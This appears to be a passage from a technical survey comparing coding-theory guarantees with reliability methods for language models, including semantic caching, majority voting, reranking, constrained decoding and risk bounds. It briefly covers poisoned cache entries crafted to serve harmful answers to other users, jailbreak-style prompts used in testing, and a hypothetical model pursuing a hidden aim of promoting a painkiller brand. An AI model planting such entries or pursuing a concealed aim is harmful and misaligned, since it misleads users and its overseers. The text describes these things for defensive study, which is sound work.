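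Giving each entry its own threshold doesn't help, because the proof concerns a single entry. vCache replaces the threshold with a curve, but the curve always rises with similarity, so the warfarin question still scores as the safer match. After enough negative labels, vCache will reuse this entry's answer less often and send both questions to the model, which protects the user but loses the valid match.

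A different measure of similarity could put the two queries in the right order. Noshad and colleagues keep vCache's rule but split each query into pieces and compare the pieces. In one example, ordinary cosine similarity matched a favourable review of a crime drama with an unfavourable review of a similar one, because both were mainly about crime. Comparing the pieces matched it with another favourable review instead. They report up to 37% more hits under the same error limits. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the method raised the hit rate on web searches only from 3.01% to 3.17% at a 1% budget, perhaps because short searches have few places to split.

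Zhang and colleagues also argue that the embeddings themselves limit every method that compares nothing else. Let V be whether a hit is valid, X the full text of both queries and the stored answer, and Z the embeddings of the two queries. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Since Z comes entirely from X,

I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z).

The last term is any information about validity that is in the text but not in the embeddings. Suppose that half of all hits are valid and that reading the text always shows which ones. The text then provides 1 bit of information about validity. If, for every pair of embeddings, the best possible guess is right 90% of the time, the embeddings provide about 0.53 bits. No threshold, curve or trained classifier that uses only the embeddings can then be right more than 90% of the time.

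The equation doesn't give the size of the loss in practice, which depends on the encoder and the queries. But one kind of loss is certain, because the query embeddings contain no information about the stored answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cache that has stored "the Matterhorn" as the answer to a question about the tallest mountain in the Alps. If someone repeats the question word for word, the similarity is 1 but the answer is wrong, because Mont Blanc is taller.

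Attackers can also craft cache entries that match other users' queries and return a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues built a defence that checks the text of the stored query and its answer as well as the embeddings. It blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of such entries, depending on their type, while rejecting 5% of legitimate ones.

### Checking whether the answer fits

A cache can also check whether a stored answer suits the new query before returning it. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this on matches of middling similarity, using a second model as the verifier. With a perfect verifier, the cache could serve an additional 20 to 28 percentage points of queries at the same error rate. A small ready-made verifier gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat prompts and did worse than a plain similarity threshold on web searches.

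Training the verifier on examples from each data set improved it enough to beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings tested. But training hurt performance on customer-support messages that spanned several years, because the share of valid matches changed over time. Like the threshold calibrated once, the verifier had learned from older traffic that no longer resembled current traffic.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues that having a language model check every doubtful match before replying would slow many requests and erode the benefit of the cache. Its design starts from a set of answers vetted in advance. When a query is close to one of these but not close enough, the user gets a reply without waiting for a check. A language model judges the match afterwards, and if it approves, later users with that query can get the vetted answer.

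*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker check that compares answers. When a new query matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache sends the stored answer only if it begins similarly. In tests, this reduced harmful matches from crafted entries to nearly zero and kept more than 90% of the cache's ordinary usefulness.

They also prove a guarantee, which brings back the idea of codewords that are far apart. Let h be a distance such that two openings more than h apart pass the check with probability below p. The proof then goes as follows:

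1. Assume that a wrong answer is always more than h/C away from the right one, where C is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Assume that the openings reflect the full answers. If the shorter answer has m tokens and the check covers k of them, the distance between the openings is more than ε^(m−k) times the distance between the answers, for some ε below 1.
3. Choose k large enough that ε^(m−k) is at least C. The openings are then more than C × h/C = h apart, so the check detects the wrong answer with probability of at least 1 − p.

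If p is 0.1, one check detects at least 90% of wrong answers, and three independent checks detect at least 99.9%.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for long answers. With C = 0.5, m = 200 and k = 20, the check leaves out 180 tokens, so ε must be at least 0.996. Each omitted token can therefore reduce the guaranteed distance by at most about 0.4%. Two answers that open with the same polite sentence and disagree later would violate the assumption.

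The first assumption is that wrong answers in the cache are at least a minimum distance from the correct one. A code designer ensures such a distance by choosing the codewords, but here it has to hold for whatever wrong answers turn up. Liang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker often wants the user to do something clearly different, which requires a clearly different text. Zhang and colleagues object that a wrong answer with similar wording can pass the check.

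That could happen with the pharmacy's two ibuprofen answers. The check covers only the opening of an answer, but these are short enough to be covered in full. Even so, a check loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases may also accept one that reverses the meaning.

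## Repeated sampling as a repetition code

LaCache can catch a wrong stored answer because a small model writes the opening of a new answer to compare it with. In an error-correcting code, the sender provides this kind of extra information. A language model normally gives one answer, with nothing to check it against. The simplest way to get such information is to ask the same question several times and return the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency.

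Suppose software asks the pharmacy's model five times whether a user can take ibuprofen with their medicine, and the right answer is "no". The five votes form a received word in a five-fold repetition code, whose codewords are "no no no no no" and "yes yes yes yes yes". These differ in all five places, so d = 5 and the majority is right if at most two votes are wrong. For any odd number n of votes between two answers, d = n and the majority is right if at most (n−1)/2 votes are wrong. The similar wording of the two ibuprofen answers no longer matters, because the software counts only "yes" and "no".

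The remaining premise of the correction theorem, the fourth, is that the number of errors has a known bound. The number of votes likely to be wrong together depends on what causes the errors.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Suppose each vote is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five is wrong if three, four or five votes are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%.

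Now add a shared cause, such as a misspelled drug name that the model misreads every time. In 2% of cases it makes all the votes wrong, and in the other 98% the votes err independently as before. The error of the majority becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%. More votes help less and less:

| Votes | Error with independent causes only | Error with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
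| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

No number of votes can bring the error below 2%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances make each vote more likely to be wrong than right. If shared circumstances lower accuracy but leave it above one half, voting still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

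The same work calculates how many independent votes n correlated ones are worth, judged by how much the vote share varies:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between two votes. With γ = 0.1, five votes are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than ten.

Hamming's obvious but expensive solution was to have three computers vote. This worked against relay failures because a relay that sticks in one machine doesn't affect the others. Five runs of one language model, however, share the same training and prompt. An opponent has to corrupt three of the five copies to defeat a five-fold repetition code, but one misleading document in the prompt can change all five of the model's votes.

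### The model's most likely answer

A repetition code recovers the message the sender transmitted, whereas voting recovers the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) analyses this for questions with two possible answers. Adding votes makes the majority answer more likely to be right if the model answers the question correctly more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if it does so less than half the time.

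A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question, so its average accuracy can rise and then fall. In one of Liu's examples, the model is right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The average accuracy is then:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 60.0% |

Unlimited voting has the same average accuracy as a single answer, but its errors all fall on the same two fifths of the questions. It always gets the other three fifths right, whereas a single answer has some chance of being right on any question. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell in this way as the number of votes grew.

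When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes differ from each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example equivalent to a pool of 20 responses, 8 right and 12 wrong. A vote among nine responses drawn at random from this pool gives the right answer 20.5% of the time when all the wrong responses agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. A model's error rate therefore doesn't determine how well voting will work.

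### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective against independent errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 1% of its moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

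GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made one move per call. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk to the next peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt.

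Instead of taking a fixed number of votes, the software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ).

For short answers, the model's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
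|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely, so even a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3), and the system made every move correctly.

This took at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total. Most moves were decided after three votes, so later votes added little to the cost. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models considered. Splitting the task into single moves mattered even more, because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the paper's cost formula implies that requesting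 10,000 moves per call would make the task cost more than 10,000 times as much as requesting one.

The system also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens and sampled another. In coding terms, this turns a likely error into an erasure, which takes less redundancy to correct. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. These answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. When the system didn't discard answers, both were wrong much more often.

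Move 10,241 needed 18 votes before the right answer won, because the model sometimes misread the third peg. The peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, but in some sample answers the model took disk 14 for the top disk and proposed putting disk 13 on it. Two of these answers made the same wrong move but listed disk 13 at opposite ends of the peg, so the software counted them as different answers.

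The puzzle suits voting because each step has one short correct answer that follows from the prompt, and software can compare answers character by character. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the experiment, describes the achievement as executing a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve the puzzle, and they state that their method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. A pharmacy can't assume this, because whether a patient can take ibuprofen depends on medical knowledge that the prompt may not contain.

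### Voting on parts of an answer

Longer texts rarely match word for word, but software can still vote on their parts. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had models correct the grammar of each sentence eight times. The software split each correction into single edits, such as changing "go" to "goes", and applied only the edits that appeared in enough of the eight versions. The resulting sentence may match none of the versions, just as a digit-by-digit vote among damaged copies can restore a message that no copy preserved intact.

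Language models tend to rewrite sentences that are already correct, and voting reduces this because unnecessary changes vary more across samples than necessary ones do. On a collection of texts with few mistakes, one model did best when the software kept only unanimous edits. The share of its edits that were right rose from 19.8% to 37.9%, but the share of mistakes it corrected fell from 61.5% to 33.1%.

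### Reranking several answers

Researchers had compared repeated sampling with repetition codes before the Tower of Hanoi experiment. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) describes the language model as a sender that transmits N acceptable answers through N noisy channels, which make some of the answers unacceptable. The decoder is a reranker, a program that orders the answers by quality and returns the top one. Any acceptable answer counts as a success, whatever its wording.

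Let ε be the probability that an answer is unacceptable. A perfect reranker fails only if all N answers are unacceptable, which has probability εᴺ if they are independent. For ε = 30%, the formulas in the paper give these error rates for different rerankers:

| How the reranker chooses | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best answer | 0.0006% | 0% |
| Picks each answer half as often as the next better one | 1.2% | 0% |
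| Picks answers with a probability that falls in a straight line from best to worst | 12.8% | 9% |
| Picks at random | 30% | 30% |

The error can therefore vanish even with an imperfect reranker, but a reranker that is better than random does not guarantee this. In the third row, the error never falls below ε².

Answers from one model are not independent, since some questions are harder for it than others. Farinhas and colleagues therefore give each question its own error rate. If these rates follow a beta distribution and the reranker is perfect, the error falls in proportion to N^−β, where N is the number of answers per question. For programming problems, they estimate β at 0.309, so halving the error takes about nine times as many answers.

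The error still reaches zero in the limit because this model of difficulty leaves out questions that the language model always gets wrong. If the language model always fails on 2% of questions, even a perfect reranker fails on them because it has no acceptable answer to choose. Farinhas and colleagues call reranking "hopeless" in the extreme case where the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong.

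Voting fails more often than a perfect reranker because the right answer has to be the most common one, while a reranker needs it to appear only once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the difference with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

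### How often wrong answers agree

A single model's answers can agree even more closely. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so five runs were no more accurate than one.

Models that reason before they answer make fewer errors, but their wrong answers to the same problem are more often identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. It answered each of 1,171 problems eight times, in two sizes and both modes. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger version on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to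 49%.

At the same time, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so relative to the errors that remained, voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and data set significantly beat a plain majority vote.

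These results make agreement a poor signal for when to abstain. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions many times. When more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time. However, the data came from students' separate runs, and the exact model versions are unknown.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors, even though their training differs. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that using several models improves accuracy only as far as it makes the errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

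### When voting makes a model worse

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave three models worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to locate the first mistake. Some solutions followed the usual route. Others took valid but unusual steps, such as first multiplying both sides by 2. The table shows how often the models judged the final answer correctly in the unusual solutions:

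| Model | One answer | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7% | 34.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 67.9% | 25.0% |

Mazdarani and Toxtli attribute this to the models' reliance on familiar solutions. Even when sampled only once, the models rejected 76% to 85% of the unusual solutions whose steps were all valid. If a model consistently treats an unfamiliar step as a mistake, voting reinforces the error.

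Voting can't account for the whole drop, however. The models always chose the most probable token for the single answers but sampled with some randomness for the votes. On a yes-or-no question, a majority is likely to be wrong only if each vote is right less than half the time. If the majority is right on 32% of the solutions, the individual votes can be right at most 32% + 68%/2 = 66% of the time on average. The sampled answers of GPT-OSS must therefore have been at least ten percentage points less accurate than its single answers, even before voting. The same calculation gives a gap of about five points for the other two models.

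Voting helped once a model had learned a better rule. After training on 27,000 labelled solutions, including unusual ones, Qwen3 correctly located the first mistake in 44.9% of the unusual solutions with a single answer and in 81.7% with a vote among seven answers. Voting probably removed occasional errors in applying the rule.

Some consistent errors depend on the wording of the prompt, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing it for each vote to make these errors more independent. Paraphrasing won't help if the model has learned something false. If a model has learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and says so in nine answers out of ten, taking the majority of five votes raises the rate of the dangerous answer from 90% to 99.1%. Even if the software refers the question to a pharmacist unless at least four votes agree, it will send the wrong answer to 92% of users. A model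 with a consistent aim of its own, such as promoting one brand of painkiller, would produce the same kind of agreement, because all five votes would serve that aim.

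## Guarantees that do not rest on a radius

A majority vote can't recover the right answer if the model consistently gives a wrong one. An operator can still guarantee something weaker: that the output satisfies a fixed rule, stays close to what a trusted model would write, or is seldom unsafe. These guarantees don't require the approved responses to be far apart or the number of errors to be limited.

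### Moving a draft into a permitted set

Projection onto the approved list always returns an approved sentence. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to free text, where there are too many permitted texts to list. It uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, working on the whole text at once rather than from left to right. At each step the model has a probability for every token at every position, and the decoded text consists of the most probable token at each position.

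After each step, the software checks whether the decoded text meets a constraint. If it doesn't, the software replaces the probabilities with the nearest ones whose decoded text does. "Nearest" here refers to Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ (P(z) / Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows when outcomes that are common under P are rare under Q. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. KL divergence is not a metric, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ and the triangle inequality can fail. That does no harm here, since the software only has to find a permitted text and not the one that the model should have written.

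Suppose the model gives "can" a probability of 60% and "cannot" 40%, and the constraint requires "cannot" to be the more likely word. The nearest distribution that qualifies lies just past 50–50, at a KL divergence of about 0.03 bits. If the model had given "can" 99%, the divergence would be about 0.92 bits. The edit distance is one word in both cases, but the KL divergence grows with the model's confidence in the word being replaced, even if that word is wrong.

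The software can't try every text, so it searches by small adjustments. Let g(y) be a score for the text decoded from the probabilities y, such as its toxicity, and τ the highest score allowed. The excess is v(y) = max(0, g(y) − τ). Starting from the draft's probabilities x, the software looks for a y that minimises

KL(x‖y) + λ v(y) + (μ/2) v(y)²,

and raises the penalties λ and μ until the excess disappears. The KL term keeps the result close to the draft.

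Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, use the same kind of projection and note that it is guaranteed to converge for convex sets, in which every blend of two permitted points is also permitted. A toxicity limit calculated by a neural network generally doesn't define a convex set, so the evidence that the projection succeeds there is experimental. An operator can still guarantee that any text released is in the permitted set by checking the final text and abstaining if it fails.

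### What zero violations means

Cardei and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 continuations of prompts chosen for their toxicity. The constraint used scores from GPT-Neo, a language model they had trained further on online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Violations without the constraint | Violations with it | Mean perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17.2% | 0% | 54.9 |
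| 0.50 | 23.2% | 0% | 59.4 |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0% | 61.6 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. It averaged 46.7 without the constraint, and the strictest limit raised it by about a third. Coherence, as scored by a language model, was about 20 with or without the constraint. This was low even without the constraint, compared with 57 for Llama 3.2, a conventional model about nine times the size.

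Zero violations means that the scorer found none. Human readers might still object to some of the texts, and searching for low scores may lead to texts that the scorer misjudges. In a stricter test with molecules, the constraint was a trained estimate of how hard each molecule would be to make, and a separate program did the final check. That program also found no violations, but under the strictest limit the method produced only 353 valid molecules, compared with 895 from the unconstrained model.

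Some constraints need no trained scorer. In one task, the model had to write a sentence with a given word in a given place, such as "mankind" as the third word from the end. The base model failed 97.5% of the time, and the constrained model never failed. In another task, the model had to count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The software can enforce a correct answer only if it can count the letters itself.

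A toxicity limit would be almost useless for the pharmacy, because "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine" is polite. A constraint that forbade this sentence for users on warfarin would have to contain the medical judgement that the model got wrong.

### Staying close to a trusted model

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. For each work, they compare the model with a safe model that had no access to it. The safe model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage by accident. If the main model's probabilities are never much higher than the safe model's, the main model is also unlikely to reproduce the passage.

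Let p(y) be the probability that the main model gives to a text y in reply to some prompt, and s(y) the probability under the safe model. A worst-case limit of k bits requires

p(y) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(y) for every text y.

Let E be any set of texts, such as all those that copy a given passage. Adding up the inequality over the texts in E gives

p(E) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(E).

A budget of 10 bits multiplies probabilities by at most 1,024, so an event that has a chance of one in a million under the safe model has a chance of at most about one in a thousand under the main one. Other budgets give:

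| Budget | Largest factor | Limit on a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 1 in 31,250 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in 977 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | about 1 in 31 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | no limit |

This works well for long passages. If the safe model would write a given 100-word passage with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, a 10-bit budget raises that to at most 2⁻²⁹⁰, which is still negligible. It works badly for short changes of meaning. If the safe model wrongly writes "can" for "cannot" in one answer out of 100, a budget of less than 7 bits is enough to let the main model make that error every time. Vyas and colleagues argue that a few bits are unlikely to matter for copyright, which protects only works with a minimum of content, but a few bits can matter a great deal in medical advice.

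### Why the budgets add up

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit one token at a time, because nobody can check it for every possible text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text so far, so the ratio between two models' probabilities is also a product. If the main model makes three successive tokens 2, 4 and 1 times as likely as the safe model does, it makes the whole text 8 times as likely. In bits, the ratios add, giving 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. If the ratio for each token stays within its budget, whatever text came before it, the ratio for the whole text stays within the sum of the budgets.

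He and colleagues mainly use an average-case limit, which caps the KL divergence instead of the largest ratio. These budgets also add across tokens, because the divergence of the whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

Their method runs a "risky" model, trained on text that includes copyrighted works, alongside a safe one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it calculates the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within the budget. The solution is

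p(token) ∝ s(token)ʷ × r(token)¹⁻ʷ,

where s and r are the safe and risky probabilities, and w, between 0 and 1, is just large enough to meet the limit. Suppose the safe model gives "cannot" 90% and "can" 10%, while the risky model gives the reverse. With w = 1/2 each word gets 50%, which uses about 0.74 bits.

Tokens on which the models agree use almost none of the budget, and the method saves the unused part for later. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains tokens to which the risky model assigns a far higher probability than the safe one does, since this suggests that the risky model has memorised the source. In the experiments, copying tended to begin early in the text.

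The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels. One pair of models was Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters that He and colleagues trained. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, the best fluency was 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the safe model alone. In biographies, the share of claims that a fact check supported reached 53%, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

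The formal limit was much looser than these results. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for texts of up to 200 tokens. Even the smallest budget adds up to about 29 bits over a full-length text, which in the worst case would allow an event to become about 485 million times as likely. That limit could still rule out copying a long passage, but for anything shorter the evidence that the method works comes from the experiment.

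### What an average-case limit leaves open

An average can stay small while a rare event becomes common. Take the one-in-a-million event again. If its probability rises to 55% and everything else keeps its relative probability, the KL divergence is

0.55 × log₂(0.55 / 0.000001) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.999999) ≈ 9.97 bits.

So an average-case budget of 10 bits permits a probability of 55%, while a worst-case budget of the same size permits 0.1%. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for the average case, but they also have to assume that the logarithm of p(y)/s(y) is rarely far from its average. In this example, the logarithm is about 19 bits for the event and −1 bit for everything else.

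He and colleagues defend the average by arguing that courts judge whether a work as a whole is substantially similar to another, and that this doesn't depend on a single improbable token. They also tested a worst-case version, which caps each token's probability at a multiple of the safe model's. It gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. An operator more concerned about one dangerous answer than many mediocre ones would need the worst-case version.

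Even a worst-case limit covers only one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy such a limit and still let a user recover a training text word for word with a fixed series of prompts that each reveal k bits. At 10 bits per prompt, a text containing 1,000 bits of information would take about 100 prompts. Cohen also shows that a single prompt can be enough if it describes a work's ideas without quoting it and the underlying training method produces a model that returns the original in response to such descriptions.

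The guarantee also does not protect against any fault of the safe model. If a prompt contains a copyrighted text and a request to copy it, the safe model will probably comply, and the limit lets the main model do the same. If a leaflet in the prompt contains the wrong advice that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, and the safe model repeats it, the main model can repeat it too without using any of its budget.

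### Bounding risk with held-out data

An operator can also measure how often a system goes wrong and calculate how much higher the true rate could be. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a system that corrects itself as it writes. Each time the language model finishes a claim, usually at a full stop or a new line, a second model, the guard, rates the text so far. If the rating is too low, the software deletes the latest claim and has the language model write another. If this goes on too long, the software adds noise to the language model's internal state to make its claims more varied.

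Kang and colleagues state that, without the added noise, the acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities if one unacceptable claim always makes the whole text unacceptable, but this isn't generally true. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and the guard accepts both. It then accepts 10% of the continuations after A and 90% of those after B. Of the acceptable texts that the model would write unaided, only 10% open with A. But after a rejection the software goes back only to the end of the opening claim, so half of its texts open with A. Constrained decoding distorted the TypeScript programs in the same way. The distortion doesn't affect the risk bound, because the bound comes from texts that the software has produced.

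To calculate the bound, the operator runs the system on N held-out prompts, which played no part in setting it up. The guard gives each output a risk between 0 and 1. Let R be the average. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average risk is below the value r that is larger than R and solves

R ln(R/r) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − r)) = ln(1/δ) / N.

The left-hand side is again a KL divergence, this time between two coins that land heads with probabilities R and r. Kang and colleagues calculate a further bound from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower. For a measured risk of 2% and a confidence of 95%, the formula above gives:

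| Held-out prompts | Upper bound on the average risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 2.5% |

The system had the lowest risk of the six methods compared when tested on harmful requests with added text designed to defeat a model's safety training. All the settings selected using the bound to keep average risk to at most 10% stayed below 10% in testing. The system took about 7 seconds per request, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and choosing the safest.

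Their theorem is worded as if it bounds the risk of each output, but the proof bounds only the average risk. If 1% of the pharmacy's users ask about ibuprofen with warfarin and all of them get the wrong answer, the average risk rises by only one percentage point. Risk is also measured by the guard's rating, so a wrong answer that the guard rates as safe doesn't count. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of question or attack may invalidate the bound. In the semantic caches, too, a threshold calibrated on early queries exceeded its error limit when the queries changed.

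### Mixing answers under a risk cap

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, limit risk separately for each prompt. Their system chooses from a list of candidate answers that includes a safe fallback, typically a refusal. They derive its rule from a game in which the system has to commit to an answer without knowing whether the user means well. Each candidate i has a helpfulness Mᵢ and a risk Δᵢ, both measured relative to the fallback, which therefore scores 0 on each. The system chooses probabilities πᵢ that

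maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

and then draws one answer at random with those probabilities. T is the cap on extra risk.

Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 10 and an extra risk of 4%, a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 4 and an extra risk of 1%, and the cap on average extra risk is 2%. The best mix gives the detailed answer to a third of users and the cautious one to the rest. The average extra risk is then 2%, and the average helpfulness is 6. The users who get the detailed answer face an extra risk of 4%, twice the cap.

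For reproducibility, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh allow an operator to send the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. This can push the risk above the cap, T. If T is 3%, the best mix gives the detailed answer a probability of two thirds, so every user would get that answer, which has a risk of 4%.

The cap also applies to scores, which may not be probabilities of harm. In the basic version, the language model rates whether each answer is harmful, and the score is the logarithm of its probability for "yes". Suppose it gives the fallback 1%, one answer 10% and another 0.1%. On the log scale, the two answers are equally far above and below the fallback, so an equal mix of them has the same average score as the fallback and counts as no extra risk. But the mix's average probability is about 5%, five times the fallback's.

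Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that the cap can be guaranteed even when the risk scores are inaccurate. If every score is within ε of the true one, a mix that meets a cap of T − 2ε under the estimated scores also meets the cap T under the true scores. The factor of 2 accounts for possible error in the fallback's score as well. Like the fourth premise of the correction theorem, this result requires a known bound on errors, which the operator has to supply.

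In one test, the system chose among 16 existing responses to each of 440 unsafe requests. People had labelled which responses complied. Using risk scores from Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, the system selected a safe response for 419 requests. With the same scores, a method that discarded every response above a fixed risk and chose the most helpful of the rest selected a safe response for at most 338.

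When language models scored the answers themselves, the results depended on the model. With LLaMA-2-7B, the rate of compliance with unsafe requests was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best of six other selection methods. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was 41.5%, compared with 22.0%. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the smaller model's worse result to poor risk scores.

Measuring risk relative to a fallback also assumes that the fallback is safe. If the fallback is a polite refusal and a customer writes that their throat is swelling after taking a tablet, refusing may be the most dangerous reply available, but its extra risk would still be measured as zero.

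### Comparison with the correction radius

| Guarantee | What is bounded | What must be trusted | Each output or an average? | Is the intended answer recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction radius | The distance from the intended codeword within which correction always works | The metric, the limit on errors, and that the sender chose the right codeword | Each output | Yes |
| Membership (Cardei and colleagues) | The output's score under a rule or scorer | The rule or scorer | Each output, if software checks the final text | No |
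| Closeness, worst case (Vyas and colleagues) | How much likelier any event is than under the safe model | The safe model | The probability of every event, for each prompt | No |
| Closeness, average case (He and colleagues) | The KL divergence from the safe model | The safe model | An average over possible outputs, for each prompt | No |
| Bounded risk (Kang and colleagues) | The average risk rating | The guard, and that future prompts resemble the held-out ones | An average over prompts | No |
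| Risk cap (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh) | The expected extra risk relative to the fallback | The risk scores and the fallback | An average over the random draw, for each prompt | No |

An operator can combine some of these guarantees. The pharmacy could send only approved sentences, which guarantees that every output is in the approved set, and use held-out questions to bound how often the sentence is the wrong one. The calculation works for any score between 0 and 1, so a pharmacist could replace the guard and mark each answer 0 if it suits the question and 1 if it doesn't. If 500 answers contained no mistakes, the true error rate would be below 0.6% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a mistake.

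The held-out questions would have to be a random sample of what customers ask, so few of them would involve emergencies. To bound the error rate for emergencies, the pharmacist would need a separate sample of emergency messages. If the system made no mistakes on 500 of those, the bound would again be 0.6%.
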